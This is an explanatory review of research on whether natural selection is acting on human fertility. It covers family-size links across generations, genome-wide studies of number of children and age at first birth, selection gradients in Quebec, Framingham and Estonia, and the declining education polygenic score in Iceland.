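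Even in France, people who grew up with more siblings are still much more likely to have three or more children, though the number of siblings no longer affects their chance of having exactly two. Of French people born between 1957 and 1966, about a fifth of only children had three or more children, compared with 55–60% of those with at least four siblings.

### How the link changes as birth rates fall

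In developing countries, people from large families have sometimes had fewer children than others. Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, used surveys of women in 40 countries in Africa, Asia, the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean. Many of the women were still having children, so he compared how many they had had by age 25. Among older women in the same surveys, number of siblings was about as strongly linked to number of children at 25 as at 45.

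The link between women's family size and their parents' was weak, and in some groups negative, among women born early in the period. It became more positive among those born later. Vogl attributes this change to education. Before birth rates fell, better-off and better-educated parents could afford more children. As the returns to schooling rose, such parents were the first to have fewer children and spend more on each. For one generation, therefore, women from the largest families were often well educated and had relatively few children. In the next generation, women from large families tended to have less schooling than others and had large families themselves.

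In Bolivia, the change took about thirty years. Among women born in 1945–1954, each additional sibling went with 0.148 more years of schooling, and each year of schooling went with 0.064 fewer children by age 25. The remaining effect of a sibling, with schooling held constant, was 0.010 children. Adding the two parts gives the total link:

0.010 + 0.148 × (−0.064) ≈ 0.

Among women born in 1975–1983, each sibling went with 0.399 fewer years of schooling, and each year of schooling with 0.130 fewer children. The total was then

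0.029 + (−0.399) × (−0.130) ≈ 0.08.

Schooling accounted for nearly two-thirds of the later link between parents' and children's family size. Genetic change could not have produced the reversal in one generation, and explaining it does not require an inherited wish for children.

Vogl also calculated how much the link raises average fertility. A mother of six contributes six times as many people to the next generation as a mother of one, so if people from large families have more children, they raise the average. He compared actual fertility with what it would have been if every mother had contributed equally. Where women had more than about four children, the difference was close to zero on average. At the lowest fertility levels in his data, it was about 4%. For a population averaging 2.5 children, that is about 0.1 of a child, which is very small compared with the fall in birth rates over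 the same decades. The difference also reflects every way family size persists between generations, including through schooling and class, so the genetic contribution could be smaller still. How far such effects might build up over many generations depends on whether the link lasts.

### Whether large families have fewer grandchildren

The long-run explanation for low fertility implies that children from large families go on to have few children of their own. If so, having a large family would bring no lasting advantage. Biologists have found this kind of trade-off in birds, whose largest clutches do not always produce the most surviving young.

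In some human populations, having more children seems to have added few or no descendants in the long run. Research cited by Vogl found that settlers in preindustrial Quebec with moderate fecundity had the most descendants after several generations. Murphy and Wang note that mothers of twins used to gain little from the extra birth in harsh conditions, because so many twins died. In rich countries today, children in large and small families survive at nearly the same rate.

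For a trade-off to cancel the advantage of larger families today, people from four-child families would need to have, on average, half as many children as people from two-child families, or fewer. In the largest set of surveys Murphy reports, they had more, with an average of 1.98 children compared with 1.67. Multiplied by family size, that is about 7.9 grandchildren for parents of four and 3.3 for parents of two. The surveys did not include children who had died before 40, but their deaths could not plausibly close a gap of this size. This agrees with the four-generation Swedish study described earlier, in which family size made little difference to how many children descendants had.

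These comparisons do not show what would happen if couples had more children than they chose to. Parents of four may differ from parents of two in health, wealth or enthusiasm for family life, and those differences may help their children have families too. But selection acts on the families people actually have, and in these populations larger families leave more grandchildren.

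## Genome-wide studies of number of children and age at first birth

Parents give their children both genes and an upbringing, so the link between parents' and children's family sizes does not show how much each contributes. Comparing the DNA of unrelated people who grew up in different homes avoids part of this problem. It also lets researchers look for the individual genetic variants involved, which twin studies cannot do.

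### How an association study works

A genome-wide association study of family size needs people who have finished having children. For *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023), Mathieson, Day and colleagues combined data from 45 groups of volunteers, 785,604 people in all. The women were at least 45 and the men at least 55. Laboratories read several hundred thousand common variants in each person's DNA. Because people inherit neighbouring variants in blocks, researchers can infer millions more by comparing each person's DNA with a reference set of sequenced genomes.

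They then take each variant in turn and fit the equation

number of children = a + b × (copies of the variant) + controls + error.

Here b is the average difference in number of children associated with each extra copy of the variant. The controls include sex, year of birth, and measures of ancestry. Ancestry is included because ancestry groups can differ in both their variants and their family sizes for unrelated reasons.

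With millions of tests, many variants will appear to affect family size by chance. To guard against this, researchers treat the genome as if it held about a million independent variants and divide the usual 5% threshold by a million. A variant passes only if chance alone would produce so strong a result less than once in 20 million tests. Neighbouring variants tend to pass together. Mathieson and colleagues found 5,283 variants that passed in men and women combined, but these represented 28 separate signals. Each signal marks a region of the genome, or locus, and further work is usually needed to find out which variant and gene there are responsible.

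These studies need very large samples because each variant's effect is tiny. A typical variant in this study was associated with about 0.02 more children per copy. In a population averaging 1.8 children per person, 25 people with two copies would be expected to have 46 children in total, compared with 45 for 25 people with no copies. If family size has a standard deviation of 1.2 children, such a variant explains at most about 0.014% of the variance.

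### Heritability from unrelated people

Researchers can estimate the combined effect of all common variants on family size without knowing which ones matter. Some pairs of strangers share slightly more variants than others. If genes influence family size, pairs who share more should have slightly more similar numbers of children.

The first step is to measure the genetic relatedness of every pair. For persons j and k, it is the average over all variants i of

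(x_ij − 2p_i)(x_ik − 2p_i) / 2p_i(1 − p_i),

where x is the number of copies a person has and p is the variant's frequency. The result is about 0.5 for siblings and close to zero for strangers. Researchers leave out close relatives, often anyone related to another participant by more than about 0.05, so that families who share a home and a way of life do not affect the result. They then find the heritability that best fits the equation

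expected similarity in the trait = heritability × relatedness,

where similarity is the covariance between two people's values once the trait has a variance of 1. If heritability is 0.10 and two people have a relatedness of 0.02, their expected similarity is only 0.002. That would be invisible in a single pair, but a sample of 5,000 people contains about 12.5 million pairs.

Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (2015), in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, were the first to apply this method to fertility. They studied 6,758 women from a Dutch health study and the British TwinsUK register, including only one twin from each pair. Common variants accounted for 10% of the variation in number of children, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 15% of the variation in age at first birth, with a standard error of 4 points. The true figure for number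 of children could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20%.

They also estimated the genetic correlation between age at first birth and number of children at −0.62, with a standard error of 0.27. A correlation of −1 would mean that every genetic influence that delayed the first birth reduced the number of children in proportion, and 0 would mean that the influences were unrelated. The estimate therefore suggests that variants associated with an earlier first birth tend to be associated with more children. These shared influences accounted for about a fifth of the observed link between a later first birth and fewer children. The variants might affect each trait separately, or they might lead to an earlier first birth, which gives women more time to have a larger family.

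In either case selection should favour earlier first births. A trait's response to selection equals its additive genetic covariance with relative lifetime reproductive success. Shared genetic influences contributed −0.07 to the correlation between age at first birth and number of children. The standard deviation of age at first birth was about 4.4 years, and the standard deviation of number of children was about 0.55 of the average number. Multiplying these three figures gives a rough estimate of −0.17 years, or about two months earlier per generation, assuming the same pattern in men. But the average age at first birth has risen by four to five years since the 1970s in the United States and nearly all European countries. Tropf and colleagues conclude that environmental change has overridden selection.

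### Whether the same variants matter everywhere

The method can also test whether genetic influences on fertility are the same in different places and periods. If they differ between the Netherlands and Australia, for example, genetic similarity between a Dutch woman and an Australian woman should predict similar fertility less well than the same degree of similarity between two Dutch women.

Tropf, Verweij and colleagues (*Mega-analysis of 31,396 individuals from 6 countries uncovers strong gene-environment interaction*, 2016) applied this test to men and women born between 1903 and 1967 in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Estonia and Australia. They split each population at the birth year from which women began to postpone their first births, which was 1939 in Australia and 1962 in Estonia. When they treated everyone as one population, common variants accounted for about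 4% of the variation in number of children and 5% in age at first birth. Among people from the same population and the same side of the split, the figures were 22% and 19%.

The published version of this work, Tropf, Lee and colleagues (2017), *Hidden heritability due to heterogeneity across seven populations*, used 35,062 people. Pooling the populations hid about 75% of the heritability of number of children and 40% of that of age at first birth. It hid none of the heritability of height, which makes a general fault in the method less likely. Simulations suggested that genetic differences between the populations were not the main cause of the loss. The more likely explanations were that variants have different effects in different environments, or that the studies had not measured quite the same thing.

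If the effects of variants do change with the environment, evolution will be slower. Suppose selection among parents favours variants that would raise their children's average family size by 4% if circumstances stayed the same. If the genetic correlation between family size in the parents' environment and in the children's is 0.5, and heritability is equal in both, the average will rise by only 2%. If the correlation is zero, gene frequencies will still change, but the children's families will be no larger on average than they would have been otherwise.

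The 2016 analysis detected no genetic influence on fertility common to all its populations and periods, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Effects shared across populations accounted for an estimated 0.7% of the variation in number of children, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so a true figure of 2% or 3% would also fit. Some effects must be shared, because studies that combine many countries do find genetic associations.

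### The variants found so far

Genome-wide studies have found more genetic variants associated with fertility as samples have grown. *Genome-wide analysis identifies 12 loci influencing human reproductive behavior* (Barban et al., 2016) combined data from 62 groups of people of European ancestry, covering age at first birth for 251,151 people and number of children for 343,072. It found ten regions of the genome associated with age at first birth and three associated with number of children, including one associated with both. *Identification of 371 genetic variants for age at first sex and birth* (Mills et al., 2021) added many more for the timing of sex and childbearing, some of which also affect impulsive or rule-breaking behaviour.

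Mathieson and colleagues raised the total number of signals for number of children and childlessness to 43. Besides the 28 already mentioned, they found six in separate analyses of men and women, and nine by comparing childless people with parents among 450,082 members of UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers. They checked 41 of the 43 in more than 34,000 Finnish women, and 35 had an effect in the same direction, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

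The genetic correlation between number of children in men and in women was 0.74. Predictions will therefore be somewhat too high if they are based on the same variants raising family size equally in both sexes. Barban and colleagues had estimated this correlation at 0.97, but from a smaller sample and with a larger margin of error.

The signals involve both physiology and behaviour. Several lie in regions that affect puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis or the age at menopause. The strongest signal is near the gene *CADM2*, where variants linked to more risk-taking are also linked to having more children. Genes active in nerve cells were over-represented near the associated variants, but the brain also controls the release of reproductive hormones, so this does not show that the variants affect the wish for children. None of the 43 signals was strongly associated with education, churchgoing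 or social deprivation, although many variants with weaker effects could be.

One region contains *FADS1* and *FADS2*, genes for enzymes that build long-chain fatty acids from the shorter ones in food. In Europe, the frequency of a variant that raises *FADS1* activity has risen from below 10% to 60–75% over the past 10,000 years. Migration explains part of the rise, but ancient DNA also gives strong evidence of selection. One hypothesis is that early farmers ate few foods containing long-chain fatty acids and benefited from making more of their own.

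Today, each copy of this version is associated with 0.0134 more children, or 0.74% of the average number. At a frequency of 65%, that advantage would make the version more common by about 0.17 percentage points per generation (0.0074 × 0.65 × 0.35). Among white British members of UK Biobank born between 1938 and 1969, its frequency rose by an estimated 0.009 percentage points a year, or 0.27 percentage points in thirty years. This is consistent with the prediction, but given the margin of error, there may have been no increase.

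Other evidence supports a real effect on reproduction. The 242 people in UK Biobank with a disabled copy of *FADS1* had on average 0.21 fewer children than others, and mice without *Fads2* are infertile unless they eat the missing fatty acids. But selection on this region began thousands of years before modern contraception, so its continuation is not a response to low birth rates. Mathieson and colleagues found no such association with number of children in 53 other regions where earlier research had found signs of past selection, including the one that allows adults to digest milk.

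Variants that alter the protein made by the gene **ARHGAP27** are associated with more children and an earlier first birth, but also with a later first period and an earlier menopause. Mathieson and colleagues suggest a trade-off between the length of a woman's reproductive life and how intensively she reproduces during it. Losing some fertile years may matter little where most women stop after two or three children. How the gene affects either trait is unknown.

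Nearly all of this evidence comes from people of European ancestry, which the researchers called "problematic", according to BioNews. A much smaller study, *Genome-Wide Association Study of Parity in Bangladeshi Women*, estimated the heritability of number of children at 0.15, but with a standard error of 0.24, so it provides almost no information about whether the European figures apply there. More recently, in *Genome-wide analyses identify 25 infertility loci and relationships with reproductive traits*, Venkatesh, Wittemans and colleagues (2025) looked for variants associated with infertility, which is only one reason people have few children.

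### How well the variants predict family size

Known variants predict very little about any one person's fertility. Barban and colleagues calculated polygenic scores from all measured variants and tested the scores in four other samples, where they explained 0.9% of the variation in age at first birth and 0.2% in number of children. Women whose score for number of children was one standard deviation higher were 9% less likely to be childless, but there was no clear association in men. The 2021 study's larger sample raised the variation explained to 5–6% for the timing of first sex and first birth. The 34 signals that Mathieson and colleagues found for number of children would together explain well under 1% of the variation, given the size of their effects.

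Tropf and his colleagues call the difference between what scores predict and what all common variants explain "hidden heritability". Part of it arises because a score uses a separate estimate for each variant, and errors in thousands of small estimates weaken the prediction, whereas the heritability method only has to estimate the variants' total effect. The rest may come from averaging effects over different countries and decades, since a variant that raises family size in one population and lowers it in another can have an average effect close to zero. Larger samples would solve the problem of imprecise estimates but not the problem of averaging.

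### Rare damaging variants

Association studies of common variants miss most mutations that seriously damage a gene, because each is rare. Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced reproductive success is associated with selective constraint on human genes*, studied damage to genes that rarely carry such mutations in the general population, a sign that selection removes them. People with damaging variants in these genes had fewer children, mainly because more of them were childless. The effect was stronger in men. It probably arose through cognitive and behavioural traits, which may have made it harder for men to find a partner.

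The researchers estimate that this loss of reproduction may account for 20% of the selection against variants that disable one copy of a gene. But these variants account for less than 1% of the overall likelihood of being childless, far less than social and economic circumstances do. They also contribute little to re-adaptation, because this selection removes harmful mutations about as fast as new ones arise. That keeps fertility from declining but does not adapt people to a new environment.

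### Which heritability to use in a forecast

Twin studies generally give higher heritability estimates than studies of common variants. Mills and Tropf report twin and family estimates for women's number of children from 24% in one Swedish group to 43% in one Danish group. But a family study, *Genetic links between post-reproductive lifespan and family size in Framingham*, found 9% in women and virtually zero in men. It used relatives in a long-running American health study and adjusted for education, smoking and country of origin.

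| Source of estimate | Number of children | Age at first birth |
|---|---|---|
| Twin and family studies, women | 24–43% | 0–35% |
| Relatives in Framingham, women | 9% | 18% |
| Common variants, same population and period | 22% | 19% |
| Common variants, British and Dutch women | 10% | 15% |
| Common variants, six countries pooled | 4% | 5% |
| Polygenic scores from 2016 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Some of the gap arises because twin estimates are too high for this purpose. They can include twins' influence on each other and combinations of variants that break up in the next generation. Estimates from common variants are also too low, because they leave out most of the effect of rare variants, which parents pass on as well. In addition, twins in a pair belong to the same country and generation, while DNA studies often combine several countries and generations. When Tropf and colleagues compared only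 people from the same population and period, much of the gap disappeared.

A one-generation forecast should use the additive heritability in that population at that time. The DNA evidence suggests about 10–22%, and perhaps somewhat more once rare variants are included. In the earlier calculation for Danish women, who averaged 1.68 children, a heritability of 35% implied that selection would raise the average by 13% in a generation. With a heritability of 22%, the increase is 8%. With 10%, it is under 4%, which would bring the average to about 1.74 children.

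A forecast over many generations should count only the genetic influences that persist as circumstances change. The pooled figure of 4% is a rough guide, though it requires a variant to have the same effect in Estonia as in Australia, which is unnecessary for a forecast about Denmark. The 2016 analysis also estimated that genetic influences common to both periods within a single population explain about 7% of the variation in number of children. This is roughly a third of the total genetic influence within one period, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. At 7%, the increase for the Danish women would be about 2.5% per generation, or 0.04 of a child.

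## Selection measured in parish records, registers and health cohorts

A forecast requires both a trait's heritability and the strength of selection on it, meaning how closely the trait is associated with having more children. Researchers have measured the strength of selection in parish registers, national population registers and long-running health studies, usually without DNA data. They have paid most attention to age at first birth. They have repeatedly found that women who start earlier have more children, yet women in most rich countries now start later than their mothers did.

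### The Lande–Arnold method

In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a way of measuring selection with ordinary regression, and it is still the standard one. Researchers take each person's relative lifetime reproductive success, w, calculated separately for men and women, and fit the line

w = a + βz + error.

Here z is the number of standard deviations a person is above or below average on the trait, and the slope β is the selection gradient.

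A straight line can miss selection for middling values. Suppose equal numbers of people are 160, 170 and 180 cm tall, and these groups average 1.9, 2.2 and 1.9 children. The best straight line is flat, so β is zero, even though people of average height have the most children. To detect this, researchers fit a curve:

w = a + βz + ½γz² + error.

In the example, γ is −0.2, and a negative γ means the curve bends downwards. If the curve peaks among values that people commonly have, selection works against both extremes, which biologists call stabilising selection. If it peaks beyond them, each further increase in the trait brings a smaller benefit. Asia Research News' *Human evolution* reports selection against both very tall and very short men.

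Traits also tend to go together. Tall people are usually heavier, so a regression on height alone would partly measure selection on weight. Lande and Arnold therefore put several traits into one regression, and each gradient then describes one trait with the others held constant. Because traits share genes, the response of one depends on selection on all of them. With two traits,

change in trait 1 = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂,

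where G₁₁ is the additive genetic variance of trait 1 and G₁₂ is its additive genetic covariance with trait 2. This is a simple case of the Lande equation, which Hereford, Hansen and Houle (2004), in *Comparing Strengths of Directional Selection*, call the fundamental equation of their field.

Selection against a trait can therefore fail to reduce it. In a hypothetical example, the selection gradient is −0.1 for height and +0.2 for weight, the additive variance of height is 0.4, and its covariance with weight is 0.3. Height then increases by 0.4 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.02 standard deviations. In *Measuring selection in contemporary human populations*, Stearns, Byars and colleagues (2010) warn that, because of such covariance, a trait under selection to decrease may rise, fall or stay the same.

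Results also depend on how researchers measure fitness. Lifetime number of children ignores the length of a generation, while measures based on annual growth include it. In *Measuring selection in human populations using the growth rate per generation*, Ewbank (2016) found that the two approaches give very different answers. In a growing population, starting early brings an extra advantage because descendants multiply sooner. Below replacement level, starting early becomes a disadvantage, and early starters gain only if they have more children. For example, if every woman leaves 0.8 daughters, a line of women who give birth at 20 shrinks to 26% of its size in 120 years, while a line that waits until 40 shrinks to 51%.

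### Earlier births on Île aux Coudres

The best-known claim that selection has changed the age at which women have children comes from Île aux Coudres, an island in the St Lawrence River in Quebec. Thirty families settled there between 1720 and 1773, and their descendants mostly married other islanders. *Evidence for evolution in response to natural selection in a contemporary human population* (Milot, Mayer and colleagues, 2011) used church registers to study women who married between 1800 and 1939. Over those 140 years, average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22.

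The islanders did not use birth control, so women who started having children earlier usually had larger families. With age at last birth and lifespan held constant, women who started one standard deviation later had about half a standard deviation fewer children who reached 15. The overall advantage of starting early was smaller, because women who started early also tended to stop early.

Selection in the right direction and a falling average do not prove genetic change. Better-fed girls mature sooner, for example, and might marry sooner too. Milot and colleagues therefore tried to estimate each woman's breeding value, the sum of the genetic effects that she can pass on:

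age at first birth = population average + breeding value + everything else.

Nobody can observe breeding values directly, so the researchers inferred them with an "animal model", which uses every relationship in a family tree. If additive genes matter, sisters should be more alike than aunts and nieces, who should be more alike than cousins. A woman whose relatives nearly all started having children early probably has a low breeding value. The island's family trees went back 4.6 generations on average and linked many distant relatives. The model also included the year of marriage, to allow for changes that affected everyone, and the parental home that sisters shared.

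A long gap between births could mean that a couple had trouble conceiving or that they had children while living elsewhere, so the researchers ran the analysis both with and without these couples.

| | With long gaps (572 women) | Without long gaps (363 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability of age at first birth | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Change in average breeding value | −2.95 years | −1.74 years |
| Probability of so large a change by chance | 0.9% | 5.8% |

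The last row comes from a test for genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that occurs in any small population. The researchers simulated genes passing at random down the island's actual family tree and counted how often this produced a trend at least as steep as the one they had estimated. The results make drift an unlikely explanation in the larger dataset but are borderline in the smaller one.

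Milot and colleagues also considered better living conditions. These should have helped more children survive, but child survival was no higher at the end of the period than at the beginning. Elsewhere in the Quebec countryside, women's age at marriage apparently stayed stable. Island families had similar land, schooling and religion, and the homes sisters shared explained only about 1% of the variation.

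Earlier studies of this kind, mostly on wild animals, had drawn serious criticism for treating predicted breeding values almost as if they were measurements, which made trends look more certain than they were, and for not ruling out drift. Milot and colleagues used a more cautious test that Jarrod Hadfield and other critics had proposed in 2010. A second criticism, which is harder to answer, is that when relatives live in similar circumstances, predicted breeding values can include some of the effect of those circumstances.

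In a follow-up, *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population*, Pelletier, Pigeon and colleagues (2017) argue that a custom passed down in families would have made mothers and daughters, or sisters, more alike than the genetic model predicts. That would be true if children copied the custom faithfully, but with imperfect copying the resemblance would fade as relatives became more distant, much as genetic resemblance does, and the model's estimate of genetic influence could include it.

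This matters because age at first birth on the island closely tracked age at marriage, with a correlation of at least 0.90, and families can influence when their daughters marry. After 1870, shipping and seasonal labour also allowed sons who inherited no farmland to marry and stay on the island. Milot and colleagues found that selection was about equally strong before and after 1870, but the new jobs could still have led people to marry earlier. Controlling for year of marriage would account for a change that reached all families at once, but not for one that reached some families first.

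The heritabilities are also high compared with the average of 0.11 that Milot and colleagues cite for contemporary populations. Some genetic change seems likely, but its size is uncertain. Taken at face value, the estimates imply a change of roughly four to eight months per generation. Pelletier and colleagues calculate that without this change the island's population would have been about 12% smaller after 108 years. Their calculation uses the same breeding values, so it is not an independent check.

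### From survival to fertility

Even on Île aux Coudres, where the average mother in the smaller dataset had 8.6 children, family size depended partly on how many of them lived. Only 7.0 reached the age of 15. A formula that the geneticist James Crow proposed in 1958 shows how much room selection has to act through early death and through fertility. If a proportion d of people die before adulthood, and V is the variance in relative number of children among those who survive, the total variance in relative reproductive success is

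d / (1 − d) + V / (1 − d).

The first term comes from early death and the second from fertility. For the island mothers, d is about 0.19 and V is about 0.21, so the terms are 0.23 and 0.25. The scope for selection through early death was therefore about the same as through fertility. For the Danish women born in 1955 and 1956, V was 0.36. If 1% of children now die before adulthood, the terms are 0.01 and 0.36, and nearly all the scope for selection lies in fertility.

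The comparison is rough because the island figures leave out childless women and so understate the variation in fertility. But it agrees with the broader pattern reported in Asia Research News, in which mortality contributes more to differences in fitness in developing countries and fertility more in developed ones.

Studies of mothers can understate the importance of survival in the past. In *Natural Selection on Female Life-History Traits in Relation to Socio-Economic Class*, Pettay, Helle and colleagues (2007) found that lifespan was under weaker selection than the other maternal traits they examined in pre-industrial Finland. But their sample included only women who had lived long enough to have a child, so it left out the strongest selection on survival.

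### Framingham and the Australian twins

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. Byars, Ewbank and colleagues (2010) used its data in *Natural selection in a contemporary human population* to measure selection on several medical traits at once and to estimate their genetic variance and covariance. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *We're not there yet*, they studied 2,238 postmenopausal women and largely removed the effects of education, smoking and contraception.

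The next generation of women was predicted to have their first child about a month earlier and reach menopause about a month later. After ten generations, first births would come five months earlier and menopause ten months later. Women would also be about 2 cm shorter and 1 kg heavier, with lower cholesterol and blood pressure.

These predictions describe the difference selection would make, other things being equal. Douglas Ewbank, one of the researchers, told Time that the changes "could be wiped out by something as simple as a new school-lunch program". Average height in Japan, for example, has risen by more than 11 cm since 1900 (Why Evolution Is True, *Are we still evolving?*, 2010), mainly because of better nutrition and medical care. Even with such gains, women would be shorter than they would have been without selection.

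Removing the effects of education and contraception makes the predictions less useful for judging re-adaptation. If some women have more children because they are less inclined to use contraception, and that inclination is partly heritable, re-adaptation would involve selection on it.

Kirk, Blomberg and colleagues (2001), in *Natural selection and quantitative genetics of life-history traits in western women*, looked for selection among Australian twins. They found heritabilities of 0.50 for age at first period, 0.23 for age at first birth and 0.45 for age at menopause. Age at first birth was the least heritable of the three, but it was the only one with a strong genetic link to fitness. The link was much weaker for age at menopause and not significant for age at first period. Selection should therefore favour earlier births in this population but have little effect on the age at which girls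 mature.

University-educated women had 35% lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling, and Catholics had about 20% higher fitness than women of other religions. But family sizes varied so much within each group that education accounted for only 2% of the variation in fitness and religion for 1%.

In Kirk and colleagues' Australian study, additive genetic effects accounted for about 39% of the variation in fitness. On Île aux Coudres, the estimates for surviving children were 4% or less, although the plausible range in the larger dataset ran up to 43%. Kirk and colleagues think the most likely reason for their high figure is that selection now acts on different traits than it did before industrialisation. This fits the argument that birth control exposes genetic differences that used to have little effect on family size. The size of the contrast is doubtful, though,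 because the Australian figure comes from twins and is well above the 10–22% that studies of common variants suggest.

### A whole population in Estonia

The studies so far cover one island, one town and a group of volunteers. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, used the national population register to study people born between 1925 and 1977. The youngest were 45 when the researchers requested the data, so nearly all had finished having children. This table compares people with the least and the most education:

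| | Women, primary | Women, tertiary | Men, primary | Men, tertiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of children | 2.14 | 1.74 | 1.64 | 1.98 |
| Gradient on age at first birth | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Gradient on age at last birth | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Selection favoured an earlier first birth in every group, but it was about twice as strong among women with primary education as among women with tertiary education. In a cohort averaging 1.9 children, a first birth one standard deviation later was associated with about 0.57 fewer children for women with primary education and 0.27 fewer for women with tertiary education. Among men, the strength of selection hardly varied with education.

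Having another child automatically raises a parent's age at last birth, so the selection gradient on that age would be positive even if nobody inherited a tendency to keep having children until later in life.

Birth spacing showed the curved pattern described earlier. γ ranged from −0.24 to −0.50, and parents whose average interval was between 1 and 1.5 standard deviations above the mean generally had the most children. Meitern and Hõrak calculated the interval by dividing the time between the first and last births by the number of children, so a parent of one child has an interval of zero. If the analysis included these parents, part of the apparent disadvantage of short intervals comes from the formula.

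Selection favored less education in women and more in men. Women with primary education had 0.4 more children than women with tertiary education, while the most educated men had 0.34 more than the least educated. If a genetic variant led both sons and daughters to stay in school longer, its disadvantage in daughters would tend to cancel much of its advantage in sons. The register exaggerates the pattern in men because it records a father only if the mother names him. Meitern and Hõrak suspect that the missing fathers are mostly poorly educated.

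The pattern in men was also new, since education made little difference to their number of children until the cohorts born around 1950. Meitern and Hõrak attribute the change to the end of the Soviet economy, in which a university graduate earned only 8% more than the average worker in 1989. Once education brought much higher pay, educated men probably became more attractive as partners. Economic reform therefore seems to have changed selection on men's education within a generation.

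The timing gradients exclude everyone without children. A woman who puts off having a baby until 40 and then cannot conceive is left out because she has no age at first birth, even though she is childless because she waited. Meitern and Hõrak cite genetic research linking variants for later first births with a higher chance of childlessness. Selection for earlier births is therefore probably stronger than these gradients show.

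### Why first births have become later

Selection favoured earlier first births throughout the Estonian study, but women's average age at first birth fell only until the cohort born in 1965 and then rose. Among women with tertiary education, it rose from 24.4 years for those born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977. Under the Soviet system, couples with a child had a better chance of getting a flat. This incentive to have children early disappeared when state socialism ended.

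Social change shifts the age at first birth much faster than selection does, which explains most of the puzzle. Selection would bring first births forward by about one month per generation according to the Framingham study, or two according to the British and Dutch estimate in the previous section. In Estonia, social change delayed first births by three years within eleven birth years. Even at the largest estimate from Île aux Coudres, selection would take more than four generations to offset a delay of that size.

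Social conditions can also keep a trait's average steady for centuries despite selection. In pre-industrial Finland, selection strongly favoured early births, and age at first birth had a strong genetic correlation with fitness. Yet Bolund, Bouwhuis and colleagues (2013) found in *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* that the average age at first birth stayed high throughout the 350 years they studied. They suggest that couples had to wait until they could afford to marry, usually in their mid to late twenties. Pettay and colleagues found that the poorest Finnish women started having children latest, although they would have gained most from starting early. These results add to the doubts about Île aux Coudres, because if economic conditions could keep marriage late in Finland, better opportunities could have made it earlier on the island.

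Some of the measured selection may also have no genetic effect. A woman who wants only one child may see no reason to hurry, so her late start and small family have the same cause. The gradient on age at first birth will then be negative even if starting late does not itself reduce the number of children. If women want different numbers of children because of their circumstances, this selection will not change the population's genes. The genetic correlations in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands make it unlikely that this explains the whole gradient, but in the British and Dutch data genes accounted for only about a fifth of the link between age at first birth and number of children.

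Finally, social change may be hiding a genetic response. If so, women would have their first child later than their mothers did, but slightly earlier than they would have with the gene frequencies of their grandmothers' generation. Detecting this requires DNA from people born in different decades.

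## Polygenic score evidence from Iceland, the United States and Britain

Polygenic scores let researchers look for genetic change that social change may be hiding. Researchers can compare average scores across birth years. They can also check whether people with higher scores have more or fewer children, and calculate how the average should change in the next generation. Most of this research uses a score for education, built from variants associated with longer schooling. According to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* (Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues, 2025), this score is more accurate than most because association studies of schooling have covered up to 3 million people. Schooling is also closely linked to the age at which people have children.

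### How the test works

Researchers use the Lande–Arnold method from the previous section, with a polygenic score as the trait. They rescale the score to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then regress relative lifetime reproductive success on it. The slope β is the expected average score of the next generation. This follows from the breeder's equation, R = h²S. A child's expected score is midway between its parents' scores, so h² is 1 and the average changes from 0 to S, the covariance between the score and relative success. Because the standard deviation is 1, that covariance equals the slope.

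Suppose half of a population scores +1 and averages 1.94 children, while the other half scores −1 and averages 2.06. Their relative success is 0.97 and 1.03, so the slope of relative success on score is −0.03. The average score weighted by number of children is (1.94 − 2.06) / 4, which is also −0.03. If the slope differs between men and women, the expected change in the average score is the average of the two slopes.

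The slope does not show why people with high scores have fewer children. The variants might keep people in school longer, or they might be more common in families that marry late. They become rarer in either case, so Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, treat natural selection as a correlation between variants and fertility. Courtiol, Tropf and Mills (2016), in *When genes and environment disagree*, define it more narrowly, as variants making their carriers more likely to reproduce. The narrower definition is closer to what re-adaptation requires, because a falling score changes how people behave only if the variants in it affect behaviour.

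### How fast the education score is falling

The longest record comes from Iceland, where a genealogical database covers nearly everyone born since 1910. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated polygenic scores for Icelanders' educational attainment from about 620,000 variants, using weights from studies of 278,948 people in other countries. The score explained 3.7% of the variation in schooling. Among 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975, women had on average 0.084 fewer children, and men 0.054 fewer, for each standard deviation increase in the score.

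Women averaged 2.84 children and men 2.73, so the slopes are about −0.030 and −0.020, and the average score should fall by 0.025 standard deviations per generation. People with higher scores also have their children later, so their descendants multiply more slowly. Including this delay, the expected fall is 0.0104 standard deviations per decade.

Kong and colleagues checked this against the scores of 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990. The average fell by 0.018 per decade, but that figure is too high. The researchers collected DNA from 1998 onwards, by which time many older Icelanders had died, and people with higher scores tend to live longer. The oldest participants therefore had higher scores than their generation as a whole. Among people born from 1940 onwards, few of whom had died, the fall was 0.012 per decade, with a standard error of 0.0024. Kong and colleagues considered 0.010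 a reasonable estimate for the whole period.

Icelandic mothers in the study had their children at an average age of 27.5 and fathers at 30, so a decline of 0.010 per decade is about 0.029 per generation. After one generation at this rate, about 51% of people would score below the previous average.

The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling. If the rest has the same relationship with fertility, the rate of change should be proportional to the square root of the variation explained. Assuming that all genetic influences together explain 30% of the variation in schooling, Kong and colleagues estimated a fall of

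0.010 × √(30 / 3.74) ≈ 0.028

standard deviations per decade, or about 0.08 per generation. They tested the rule with a weaker score that explained 2.5% of the variation. The rule predicted that the stronger score would fall 1.22 times as fast, and it did.

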